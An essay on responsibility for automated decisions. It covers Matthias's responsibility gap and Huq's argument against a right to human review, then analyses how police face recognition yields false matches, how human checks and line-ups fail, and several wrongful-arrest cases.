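Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that responsibility depends on control. On his account, a person is responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts, can freely form a decision and have alternatives to choose from. He gives the example of someone whose candle burns his house down. People hold him responsible if the candle was ordinary, but blame the manufacturer if it exploded.

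Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted what the lift would learn, and the building's operators didn't tell it to make him wait. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to be held responsible, and calls this a responsibility gap.

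Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer for what such a weapon chose to do, and that punishing the weapon would make no sense. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Matthias and Sparrow would find the same gap in responsibility when a self-driving car hits someone.

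In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias calls putting a person in the loop a "trivial solution" to the gap. The software was meant for rural areas with no experienced pathologist, and he says that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine.

A face search is still useful when a detective has to check its result, because she and the software do different jobs. The software can compare a robber's face with a million photographs, which she couldn't do, and she can then find out where the man it matched was on the evening of the robbery.

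Matthias's own conditions for responsibility are a fair test of whether she fills the gap. If she has a day to investigate and can drop the lead without trouble, she knows the relevant facts, decides freely and has an alternative, so she is responsible for the arrest. If she instead gets a single name, has five minutes and works for a superior who expects an arrest after every match, she has very little control, even though she signs the form. Blaming her would then make her a moral crumple zone, which is the same injustice Matthias wanted to spare programmers.

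Even in the better case, the detective is responsible only for the arrest. The vendor trained the software, and a police chief decided to buy it. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without proper warnings, and he seems to understate how much this concedes. People who release a machine knowing that it will make some errors have chosen to take that risk, even if they can't foresee any particular error. A legislature can also make a company pay for the harm without proof that anyone was at fault, so that victims are compensated even when no one can be blamed.

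The gap is widest where a machine keeps learning while it works, as the lift does. Waymo's engineers had more, though not complete, control over how their cars treated school buses. The Irish Times (2023) reports Matthias's view that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple.

### Huq's case for better machines

Huq discusses a case described by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the case troubling, but he asks how a right to human review of every such decision would affect everyone else.

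Reviewers make errors as well as correcting them. Suppose software classifies 100 people and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of those errors, which removes 10, but she also overturns 15 per cent of the 80 correct results, which adds 12. There are now 22 errors instead of 20. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

f / g > (1 − e) / e

where e is the software's error rate, f is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and g is the share of its correct results that she spoils. With an error rate of 20 per cent, f has to be more than four times g. With an error rate of 5 per cent, it has to be more than 19 times g. Almost any review would have improved on Michigan's MIDAS system, whose automated fraud findings were mostly wrong, but improving on good software is hard.

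Huq cites two studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk assessment made its predictions less accurate. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes research in which adding a human made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. The probation studies are limited, though, because they judged overrides by whether people went on to offend. If an officer cancels Owen's visit for his mother's sake and he is later arrested, the officer's kindness looks like an error. Huq would reply that mercy is a favour nobody has a right to.

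Huq's example of arbitrary human discretion comes from American federal courts. Judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which he describes as a very elementary algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then increased sharply and in some places almost doubled. One study he cites found that a defendant could get six more months in prison just by being assigned a harsh judge, and some studies also found wider racial disparities. This is evidence that a defendant's sentence came to depend more on luck and perhaps on race, which is hard to reconcile with deciding each case on its merits. It isn't evidence that judges became less accurate, because nobody can measure the correct sentence.

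Reviewing only the decisions that people object to might catch cases like Catherine Taylor's, but Huq expects the objections to come from people with money and know-how, whether or not they are right. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge low grades that their children deserved. If flawed human reviewers give in to them, the total number of errors rises.

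Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. People would challenge the tool and its overall performance, including its effects on privacy and equality, and the remedy would be a better tool. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums this up as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Insisting on human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes after residents objected, and went back to human decisions that found far fewer.

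Unlike a water pipe, however, a person may have a mother to nurse and can explain the situation. Owen can explain his, and a well-calibrated tool still gave him a misleading score. Taylor's case also matters beyond its effect on the total number of errors, because an agency that won't look at her proof arguably wrongs her in a way that greater accuracy elsewhere doesn't make up for. This doesn't always require a human decision. An online form could correct a mistaken record, because the software already has a field for it. The case of Owen's neighbour is harder, because somebody has to decide whether the story is true and how much difference it should make.

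Solove and Matsumi (2024) reject the argument that machines should decide because people are flawed. They say that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. They agree with Huq that people often review algorithmic output badly, but they don't think this is a reason to hand the decision to the machine.

Huq limits his position in ways that bring him closer to his opponents. He is writing about government decisions made in large numbers, with enough past data to support good predictions. He would also keep machines out of decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". That rule could allow a machine to run a face search or produce a risk score, but probably not to decide whether to arrest the man at the top of the list or visit Owen this week.

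### Arrests, patrols and driving

All three arguments apply to arrests. An arrest singles out one person, who may have an alibi that no database contains. The arresting officer's role gives her duties towards him, much like the judge's in Susienka's example. The detective can meet Matthias's conditions if she has time and a real choice. The arguments apply in the same way to a risk score that sends police to a particular person's home.

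A patrol list is different because a crime forecast concerns a place. When the sergeant sends a car to a street, nobody has yet judged any of the people who live there. American law makes a comparable distinction. Huq explains that people have no right to a personal hearing about a general regulation, however much it affects them, but they may have one when the government takes something from a few people because of facts about them. By analogy, the residents should have a say in how police use forecasts, perhaps through the city council, but not a review of every night's list. Individual justice and dignity become relevant when an officer stops someone. The forecast contains no information about that person, so the officer has to judge them on what she can see and hear. Responsibility is relevant from the start, because the sergeant can strike a street off the list and the chief can stop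 using the software.

Driving gives the least support to a right to a human decision. When a child runs into the road, a car shouldn't assess her merits, and nobody could hear her case before it brakes. Susienka excludes vehicles from her argument because their decisions are often too urgent for a person to take back control, and because she is concerned with duties that arise from particular relationships. She draws on writers who object to programming cars with the public's preferences about whom to kill, but their objection is to rules that engineers might write, and putting a person at the wheel wouldn't remove it.

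Responsibility matters as much in driving as in policing, but when a car crashes, there may be no person who approved the car's decision and can take responsibility for it. The remote agent in Austin answered one question about a school bus and can be responsible for that answer at most. The company is responsible for the rest because it chose the car's design and the streets it would use, and decided when it was ready.

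## How a face search produces a false match

The detective who takes responsibility for an arrest starts from a list of names that face recognition software produces in a few steps. An innocent man can be at the top of that list even if every step works as designed.

### From a still to ten faces

The software first looks for a face in the still and locates the eyes. Sometimes it can't find them, or it picks the wrong face. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that UK police forces use to search their shared Police National Database. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that a small face in the background caused a false recognition in some searches. An operator can correct such mistakes by marking the eyes manually.

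A neural network then converts the face into a template, which is a list of numbers (a vector). Developers train the network on many photographs, adjusting it until two photographs of one person give similar numbers and photographs of different people don't. Older programs compared landmarks that engineers had chosen, but a modern network learns its own features, so nobody can say that a particular number stands for the width of the nose.

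Next, the software compares the robber's template with every template in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose a template had only two numbers, and the robber's was (0.8, 0.6). Because all these vectors have length 1, the software can score a comparison by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products. A man whose template was (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and a man whose template was (1, 0) would score 0.8. With a match threshold of 0.9, the software would report only the first man. Finally, the software ranks everyone above the threshold and returns the highest scorers, up to a limit that the police choose.

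A score of 0.96 means that the two photographs are very similar by this network's measure, not that there is a 96 per cent chance that the first man is the robber. Another company's network would score them on a different scale.

### When the robber isn't in the database

If police have never photographed the robber, software without a threshold will still return ten faces, all of other people, because some ten photographs have to be the most similar, just as every school class has a tallest child. A threshold makes an empty list possible, but a search of a large database will often still return faces.

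The expected number of false candidates is the number of photographs in the database multiplied by the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold:

E = N × f

With one million photographs and a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the search returns about ten false candidates. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false candidate is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate and N is the number of photographs. Here that chance is more than 99.99 per cent.

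The same software can therefore be very reliable on a phone and unreliable in a police search. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL test puts the Police National Database at about 19 million custody photographs. Police in Western Australia compared passers-by with a watchlist of only around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. The table shows how many false candidates to expect in one search, assuming one photograph per person on the watchlist.

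| Search | Photographs | At 1 in 100,000 | At 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Western Australia's watchlist | 4,000 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| A large police database | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Police National Database | 19,000,000 | 190 | 19 |

This is why identification needs a higher threshold than verification to be equally safe, as *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper also says that, on images like those governments typically use, modern systems can miss fewer than 1 per cent of true matches with a false match rate below 1 in a million. This is much better than older software, but a rate of exactly 1 in a million would still give 19 false candidates per search of the national database.

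The formula treats everyone in the database as an average stranger, but relatives are more likely to match each other. NPL's volunteers included a pair of identical twins, and their scores against each other fell in the range typical of two photographs of one person. In February 2024, London's live cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a photograph of his brother, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

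### What a change of threshold costs

NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. The custody photographs included equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's reference photograph was in the database, and in another 3,914 it wasn't.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But the photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and stills from shop cameras are often much worse.

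The next table shows the results at five thresholds. The second column gives the share of searches that found the right person. The remaining columns give the share that returned a false candidate when the person wasn't in the database, first for all volunteers and then by group.

| Threshold | Right person found | False candidate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
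| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 lets the system find seven more people per hundred searches, but about three more searches per hundred return a false candidate. Lowering it again to 0.7 adds less than one more person found per hundred searches and another thirty searches with a false candidate.

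The real database is about a hundred times larger than the one in the test. If it contained the same mix of people, a threshold of 0.8 would give nearly three false candidates per search instead of roughly three per hundred searches. Even at 0.9, finding no false candidates among 180,000 photographs doesn't mean there would be none among 19 million.

The Home Office says that the threshold police use finds the true match in over 99 per cent of searches. In NPL's test, only thresholds of 0.8 and below reached that rate. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the actual threshold is secret. They obtained documents showing that police chiefs raised it after learning in September 2024 that the software was biased. The share of searches with a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting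 fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

That drop is much larger than NPL's results would suggest if most of the potential matches had been correct. Many of the lost leads were probably false matches, and police probably also upload stills so poor that true matches score low. The forces' complaint was legitimate, since a missed match can leave a rapist unidentified, but the fall in leads doesn't measure how many correct matches they lost.

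### Whose faces the software confuses

In NPL's tests at a threshold of 0.8, 9.9 per cent of searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a false candidate, compared with 0.1 per cent for White women. These figures are the basis for reports that the software is almost 100 times more likely to return a false candidate for Black women. At 0.7 the figures are 71.6 and 14.9 per cent, so the ratio falls to about five, but false candidates are far more common in both groups. The larger ratio is also imprecise, because the software made so few errors on White women at 0.8 that one or two more would have changed it a lot.

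At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false candidates, but it missed people in some groups more often than others. It found 98 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of White volunteers and 87 per cent of Black volunteers (83 per cent of Black men).

A false match usually harms somebody in the database who looks like the person in the still, and most false candidates share that person's ethnic group and sex. A group's risk therefore also depends on how often police search for its members. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37 per cent of the false candidates ranked first. When NPL adjusted the mix of searches to match arrests in England and Wales, their share fell to 9 per cent, but they account for only about 1 per cent of those arrests. White men account for 69 per cent of the arrests and made up 29 per cent of the false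 candidates ranked first.

Concern about such differences goes back at least to *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested programs that classify a face as male or female, which is a different task from matching. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as showing significantly higher error rates on darker-skinned people, and adds that better technology has since narrowed some gaps.

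The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2019 that most of the face recognition algorithms it studied performed differently across demographic groups. Software from the German company Cognitec searches the Police National Database. In a more recent NIST test, a Cognitec algorithm misidentified West Africans almost seven times as often as Europeans, according to Biometric Update's *NSW Police abandons Cognitec’s facial recognition*. The algorithm's highest false match rate was 0.538 per cent, for West African women aged 65 to 99. By the formula above, a search for one such woman among 1,000 photographs of other people would return about five false candidates.

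Training data are probably one cause. A network trained on few photographs of Black women learns less well to tell them apart and tends to give them similar templates, so a single threshold accepts more false matches among them. Edakoth and colleagues name image quality as another influence on accuracy. A group with more photographs in the database also has more chances of producing a false match. This imbalance can't explain NPL's results, because its database was balanced. NPL measured the differences but did not identify their causes.

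Newer software may be less biased. The national database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's program when version 5.9 was current, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and says police can use it at settings with no significant demographic differences. It plans to make the software available to forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

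### One set of alerts and several error rates

A live camera runs a new search for every face that passes, but against a short watchlist. Western Australia's police tried this from June to October 2026 with cameras on or near marked vehicles. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives final figures of 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts (nine of them incorrect) and 122 arrests.

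The force reports an error rate of 0.00065 per cent, which is the nine wrong alerts divided by the number of faces. For a passer-by, the chance of a wrong alert is therefore about 1 in 153,000. An officer who has just received an alert needs a different figure, the nine wrong alerts divided by all 292 alerts, or 3.1 per cent. For the interim results after three months, Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported eight wrong alerts in 905,117 faces, or 0.0009 per cent, but that was 3.8 per cent of the 209 alerts.

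Neither figure is a false match rate in the sense used above. If the software compared each face with about 4,000 people, it made about 5.5 billion comparisons, and about 1 in 600 million produced a wrong alert. Even at that rate, about 1 in 32 searches of 19 million photographs would return a false candidate.

The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past the cameras. If only a tenth as many had walked past, the cameras would have raised about 28 correct alerts and still about nine wrong ones. Roughly a quarter of the alerts would then have been wrong, with no change in the software.

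Convictions are a better test of whether arrests were worthwhile than of whether the software recognised the right people, because a court may acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia would still use them to calculate the error rate. In Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), he argues that the true rate will be known only when the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that it would be 50 per cent if half of them weren't convicted.

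Live systems have improved a lot. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police got 2,297 false alerts and 173 true ones, according to ZDNet's *Facial recognition system had 7 percent hit rate*. The force blamed poor images and an old algorithm. Its supplier, NEC, said large watchlists cause many false alerts and that it preferred lists in the tens of thousands or smaller.

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses a watchlist of about 17,000 people. In the year to September 2025, the Met scanned more than three million faces and counted ten false alerts. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives a total of 2,077 alerts for the same period, so about 0.5 per cent of alerts were false. Officers spoke to six of the ten people, each for less than five minutes, and arrested none of them, according to the BBC's *No arrests from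 false facial recognition alerts*.

Eight of the ten people falsely matched were Black. The Met calls the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about once in 18 times, but if a third were, only about once in 300.

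None of these counts includes misses, because a camera that fails to recognise a wanted man raises no alert.

### What the arrests are evidence of

The Met made 962 arrests in that year after live deployments, and more than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* reports that by November 2026 the Met credited the technology with contributing to more than 3,000 arrests since 2024, and said that more than 2,000 of those arrested had appeared in court.

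Some of these cases are hard to dismiss. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's use of live facial recognition, describes one in The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. The cameras picked out a convicted paedophile who was holding hands with an eight-year-old girl, and he is now back in prison. In Western Australia, facial recognition cameras found a woman whose arrest warrant had been outstanding for 426 days.

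The total is harder to interpret, because police would have caught some of these people anyway, and the officers beside the camera van could have made other arrests elsewhere. Arrests during a deployment also don't always come from a match. Suffolk's police reported four arrests in three operations in August 2026, two of them in an operation that produced no alerts. The British government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of the arrests or convictions that live facial recognition leads to.

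The Met also claims that its cameras reduced crime. It fixed cameras to lampposts and buildings in Croydon, south London, for six months, scanned 470,000 people and made 173 arrests, with one false alert. Crime in the area fell 10.5 per cent from the same period a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The cameras may have helped, but crime could have fallen for other reasons. Only a comparison with similar districts without cameras would help show whether the cameras made a difference.

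Live results are also weak evidence about the detective's search. Police use live cameras to find people they already have a reason to look for, while her search gives them their first reason to suspect anyone. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* draws the same distinction. After a live alert, officers mainly have to check that they have stopped the right person. Even if the detective's top candidate is the man in the still, she has to find out whether he is the robber or just another customer.

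## How people check a face match, and how the check fails

Police rules commonly treat a face search as a source of leads, which officers have to check before they arrest anyone. Four checks could clear an innocent man at the top of the detective's list. First, an analyst, who may work for another agency, compares the candidates with the still and should pass on a name only if the two faces seem to belong to one person. The detective then looks for evidence unrelated to the face, such as phone records or an alibi. She may also show a witness a line-up, which mixes the suspect's photograph with those of people the police know to be innocent (fillers). Finally, she asks a judge for a warrant. Police in the United States ordinarily need a warrant supported by probable cause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains. Probable cause means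 good enough reason to believe that this person committed the crime. The judge usually knows only what the detective has written down.

### Comparing two strangers

People easily recognise their friends in bad photographs, but they are much worse at telling whether two photographs show the same stranger, which is what the analyst has to do.

Edakoth and colleagues measured how often people catch the software's mistakes. They ran four commercial algorithms on photographs of about 2,000 people and selected pairs of different people that each algorithm had scored as very similar. Then 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison each judged twelve pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person, on a scale from "certainly different" to "certainly the same". The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, there was no time limit, and the volunteers didn't know what the algorithm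 had decided.

Participants accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches that passed only a loose threshold, with a false match rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. They accepted 21 per cent of the false matches in the strict range, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. They recognised only 67 per cent of the true matches, though the researchers had deliberately chosen true pairs with low scores.

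A strict threshold removes the strangers who look only a little like the person in the still, so the few who remain are harder for people to reject. That doesn't justify loosening the threshold, because moving from the loose range to the strict one cuts the number of false matches about a hundredfold, while the share of them that people accept rises only two and a half times. But a police force that tightens its threshold can expect its analysts to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. The choice of software matters too, because the volunteers accepted false matches almost twice as often with some algorithms as with others that were about equally accurate.

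These results give a rough idea of what would happen to the detective's ten faces. Suppose, as before, that the robber isn't in the database and that all ten are strangers who passed a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. If an untrained reviewer accepts 21 per cent of them, the expected number left is

10 × 0.21 ≈ 2

and the chance that at least one is left is 1 − 0.79^10, or about 91 per cent.

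This calculation assumes that the reviewer judges each face separately, that the still is as clear as the photographs in the experiment, and that the ten candidates are as hard to reject as the test pairs. The test pairs were the highest-scoring in each range, so real candidates may be somewhat easier to reject. Stills from shop cameras are usually less clear than the photographs, which makes the faces harder to judge. A real reviewer might also choose one face instead of accepting two, but she would still have chosen an innocent man.

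Even if the robber is on the list with nine strangers, about three in four of the faces the reviewer accepted would belong to the wrong person. She would accept the robber 67 per cent of the time, and an average of 1.9 strangers per list.

Training improves people's accuracy at checking face matches, but doing the job every day may not. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of candidates that software had drawn from a passport database, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better than students, while specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

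*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) also found a large gap between forensic examiners and students. The study used 20 difficult pairs of photos and measured the chance that someone would rate two photos of the same person as more alike than photos of two different people. Guessing would score 0.5. The median examiner scored 0.93, the median student 0.68 and the best algorithm 0.96. Combining one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings.

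That combination worked because the examiner and the algorithm judged the faces independently. In a police search, the analyst judges the faces after the software and usually knows what it decided. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were, and told some of them that a computer or another person had already judged the pair to be the same or different. These verdicts shifted the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the scale. The volunteers were still as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but after reading "same" they called pairs a match on less resemblance.

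They deferred to a human's verdict as much as to a computer's, so they weren't showing a special trust in machines. The volunteers who accepted 21 per cent of close false matches hadn't seen any verdict, so an analyst checking the ten candidates will probably accept more if she has just read "match" on her screen.

### Why a line-up after a search proves so little

If the analyst gets it wrong, a witness who saw the robber is a poor safeguard. The software chose the innocent man because he looks like the robber, and the witness is likely to choose him for the same reason.

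The fillers make this worse. Police pick them to resemble the suspect, so that he doesn't stand out. If the suspect is an innocent man whom a face search found because he looks like the robber, the fillers are chosen to look like him rather than like the robber. He will usually be the closest match to the face the witness remembers, even though the police followed the ordinary rules for a fair line-up.

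Suppose a witness would pick the real robber from a line-up 60 per cent of the time. If police found an innocent suspect through a tip about his spending, he would look no more like the robber than the fillers do, and she might pick him 10 per cent of the time. Her choice would be six times as likely if the suspect was guilty as if he was innocent. If police found him through a face search, he would probably look like the robber, and she might pick him 40 per cent of the time. Her choice would be only one and a half times as likely if the suspect was guilty. A detective who put the chance of guilt at 10 per cent before the line-up should raise it to 40 per cent if the witness picks a suspect found through the tip, but only to about 14 per cent if she picks one found through the face search.

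The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against police use of the technology, makes the same argument in several court cases. In a brief about Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2023, the ACLU (2024) called an identification that rests only on a face search "inherently suggestive". ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a complaint in a later case, says that witnesses picked the wrong person from a line-up in more than half of 15 known wrongful arrests. We can't tell from that share how often line-ups clear innocent people, because a suspect whom the witness rejects is less likely to be arrested and counted.

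Officers who compare the photographs themselves have the same problem as the witness. In 2021 someone on a mailing list for police and private investigators ran a bank's picture of a fraudster through face recognition and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. A Maryland detective told a court that he had confirmed the match by comparing her photograph with the fraudster's. Williams spent six months in jail in a state she had never visited, according to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026).

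### Four arrests

If Robert Dillon's complaint is right, his arrest went wrong at every step. On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer photographed the restaurant's security video as it played on a computer screen, and the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures of the suspect to other agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search and reported a "93% match" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away.

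According to the ACLU of Florida, the sergeant didn't check whether the pictures were good enough or say how many other candidates the software had returned, and O'Connell didn't ask. O'Connell phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was him.

The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away. O'Connell requested a search of licence plate cameras, which found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days on either side. He did not look for records of the suspect's order, which the man had probably placed by phone. The police did check evidence that didn't depend on the face, and it counted against the match, but O'Connell still applied for a warrant.

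The manager had picked Dillon from six photographs two days before the licence plate result came back, and had written that she was "100% percent sure". She had been busy working during the incident, which had happened more than two months earlier. Nobody showed the girl photographs. The warrant application included the 93 per cent match and the manager's choice, but not the licence plate search, the regular customer, the scar or Dillon's denial. A judge signed it the next day, and police arrested Dillon at home in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

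This is Dillon's side of the case. The sheriff's office has declined to comment because of the lawsuit, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. The same office arrested Jalil Richardson, who lived in North Carolina, over a stolen car, and he spent 86 days in jail. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that the software gave an "85 percent match", that time cards showed Richardson at work, and that a photo line-up was the only other step police had identified. The office said it was wrong to assume that face recognition had been the deciding factor. Sheriff T.K. Waters had said earlier, about Dillon's case, that he would throw out an officer who offered him a face match as probable cause.

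Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit in January 2020 showed the problem with line-ups. Police were looking for a man who had stolen watches from a shop, and a facial recognition search using a still from the shop's video returned Williams's driving licence photograph. They showed a photo line-up to a security contractor who hadn't seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. She picked Williams, and police held him for about 30 hours. She was comparing photographs, as the software had, so her choice was hardly a second source of evidence.

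Two police departments responded differently to the same face match in the case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. In spring 2025 a woman used false identity documents to commit bank fraud in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Police ran a photograph from one of the documents through Clearview AI, a face search service, which returned Lipps as a match. 24 Chasa's *Американка прекара 108 дни в затвора заради погрешно лицево разпознаване с AI*, a Bulgarian report on the lawsuit she filed in September 2026, says that West Fargo's police declined to charge her because nobody had confirmed the match. Fargo's police treated the match as an identification.

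According to the lawsuit, the Fargo detective didn't check Lipps's bank or travel records, didn't show a line-up to the bank tellers, and ignored a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the security video didn't have. Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July, and she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before being taken to North Dakota. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, after her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee. Fargo police could have asked for those records before the arrest.

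Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, said that prosecutors had found enough probable cause to charge her and that "the system isn't perfect", as Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports. The city later admitted mistakes in the investigation. West Fargo had the same software output but refused to charge her, which suggests that an ordinary police department can stop a false match when it insists on confirmation.

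In September 2023 a casino in Reno, Nevada, stopped Jason Killinger because its cameras had matched him to a man it had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger showed a driving licence that should have cleared him, since it had his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. A police officer, Richard Jager, phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity. Jager said he suspected that someone at the licensing office had helped Killinger get a false identity, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

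Once Jager had accepted the match as certain, a genuine licence looked to him like evidence of a conspiracy, so more documents might not have helped. He later testified that the arrest should never have happened and that he had needed corroboration. He also said his department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses. The city's lawyers described the casino's software as "so reliable" that officers asked for its help with suspects.

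A later check did work. A prosecutor couldn't confirm that Killinger was the banned man and sent the case to a detective, Monique Sheahan, who watched police video of an earlier encounter with the banned man and saw that he wasn't Killinger. Court records show that she was told not to write a report calling the arrest wrongful, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The casino's security director estimated that about 10 per cent of alerts were false, while a former guard said it was closer to 50 per cent. Either figure would have given Jager good reason to trust the licence.

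### Why fifteen known cases are not an error rate

By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on a false match, up from 14 in April. These totals show that the checks can fail, but they don't measure how often.

Calculating an error rate requires a denominator, such as the number of searches or the number of arrests that followed a search, but no national count of either seems to exist. Florida's shared system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month. Most of them probably don't lead to an arrest, so dividing 15 by the number of searches would understate the danger to a suspect.

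The 15 are also only the cases that have become public. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, and his case became public in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public. The complaint's list doesn't include Killinger, and some people may never find out that a face search led police to them. The list also leaves out cases in which detectives used the software carefully. The known cases are most useful for showing which checks failed, and the same few failures recur.

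### Half a minute beside a camera

An officer beside a live camera can't order phone records, but she can ask the person in front of her who they are. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, researchers at the University of Essex, watched six trials by the Metropolitan Police for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They could analyse 42 alerts. Operators rejected 16 of these as not credible. Officers lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person.

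If the operators were right about all 16 rejections, they caught about half of the 30 alerts known to be false. Fussey and Murray thought officers tended to presume they should intervene when the system raised an alert. Only about 1 in 200 of the Met's more recent alerts was false, which is good for passers-by as a group but may make the check harder. An officer who doubts an alert now will nearly always be wrong, and the few false alerts will often involve people who look alike.

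For example, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, the community worker whom a camera matched to his brother, near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. They questioned him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, according to the High Court of Justice's summary of his case in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The match left an innocent man having to show, under threat of arrest, that he wasn't someone else. The Met might still not count this as a serious failure, since he wasn't arrested.

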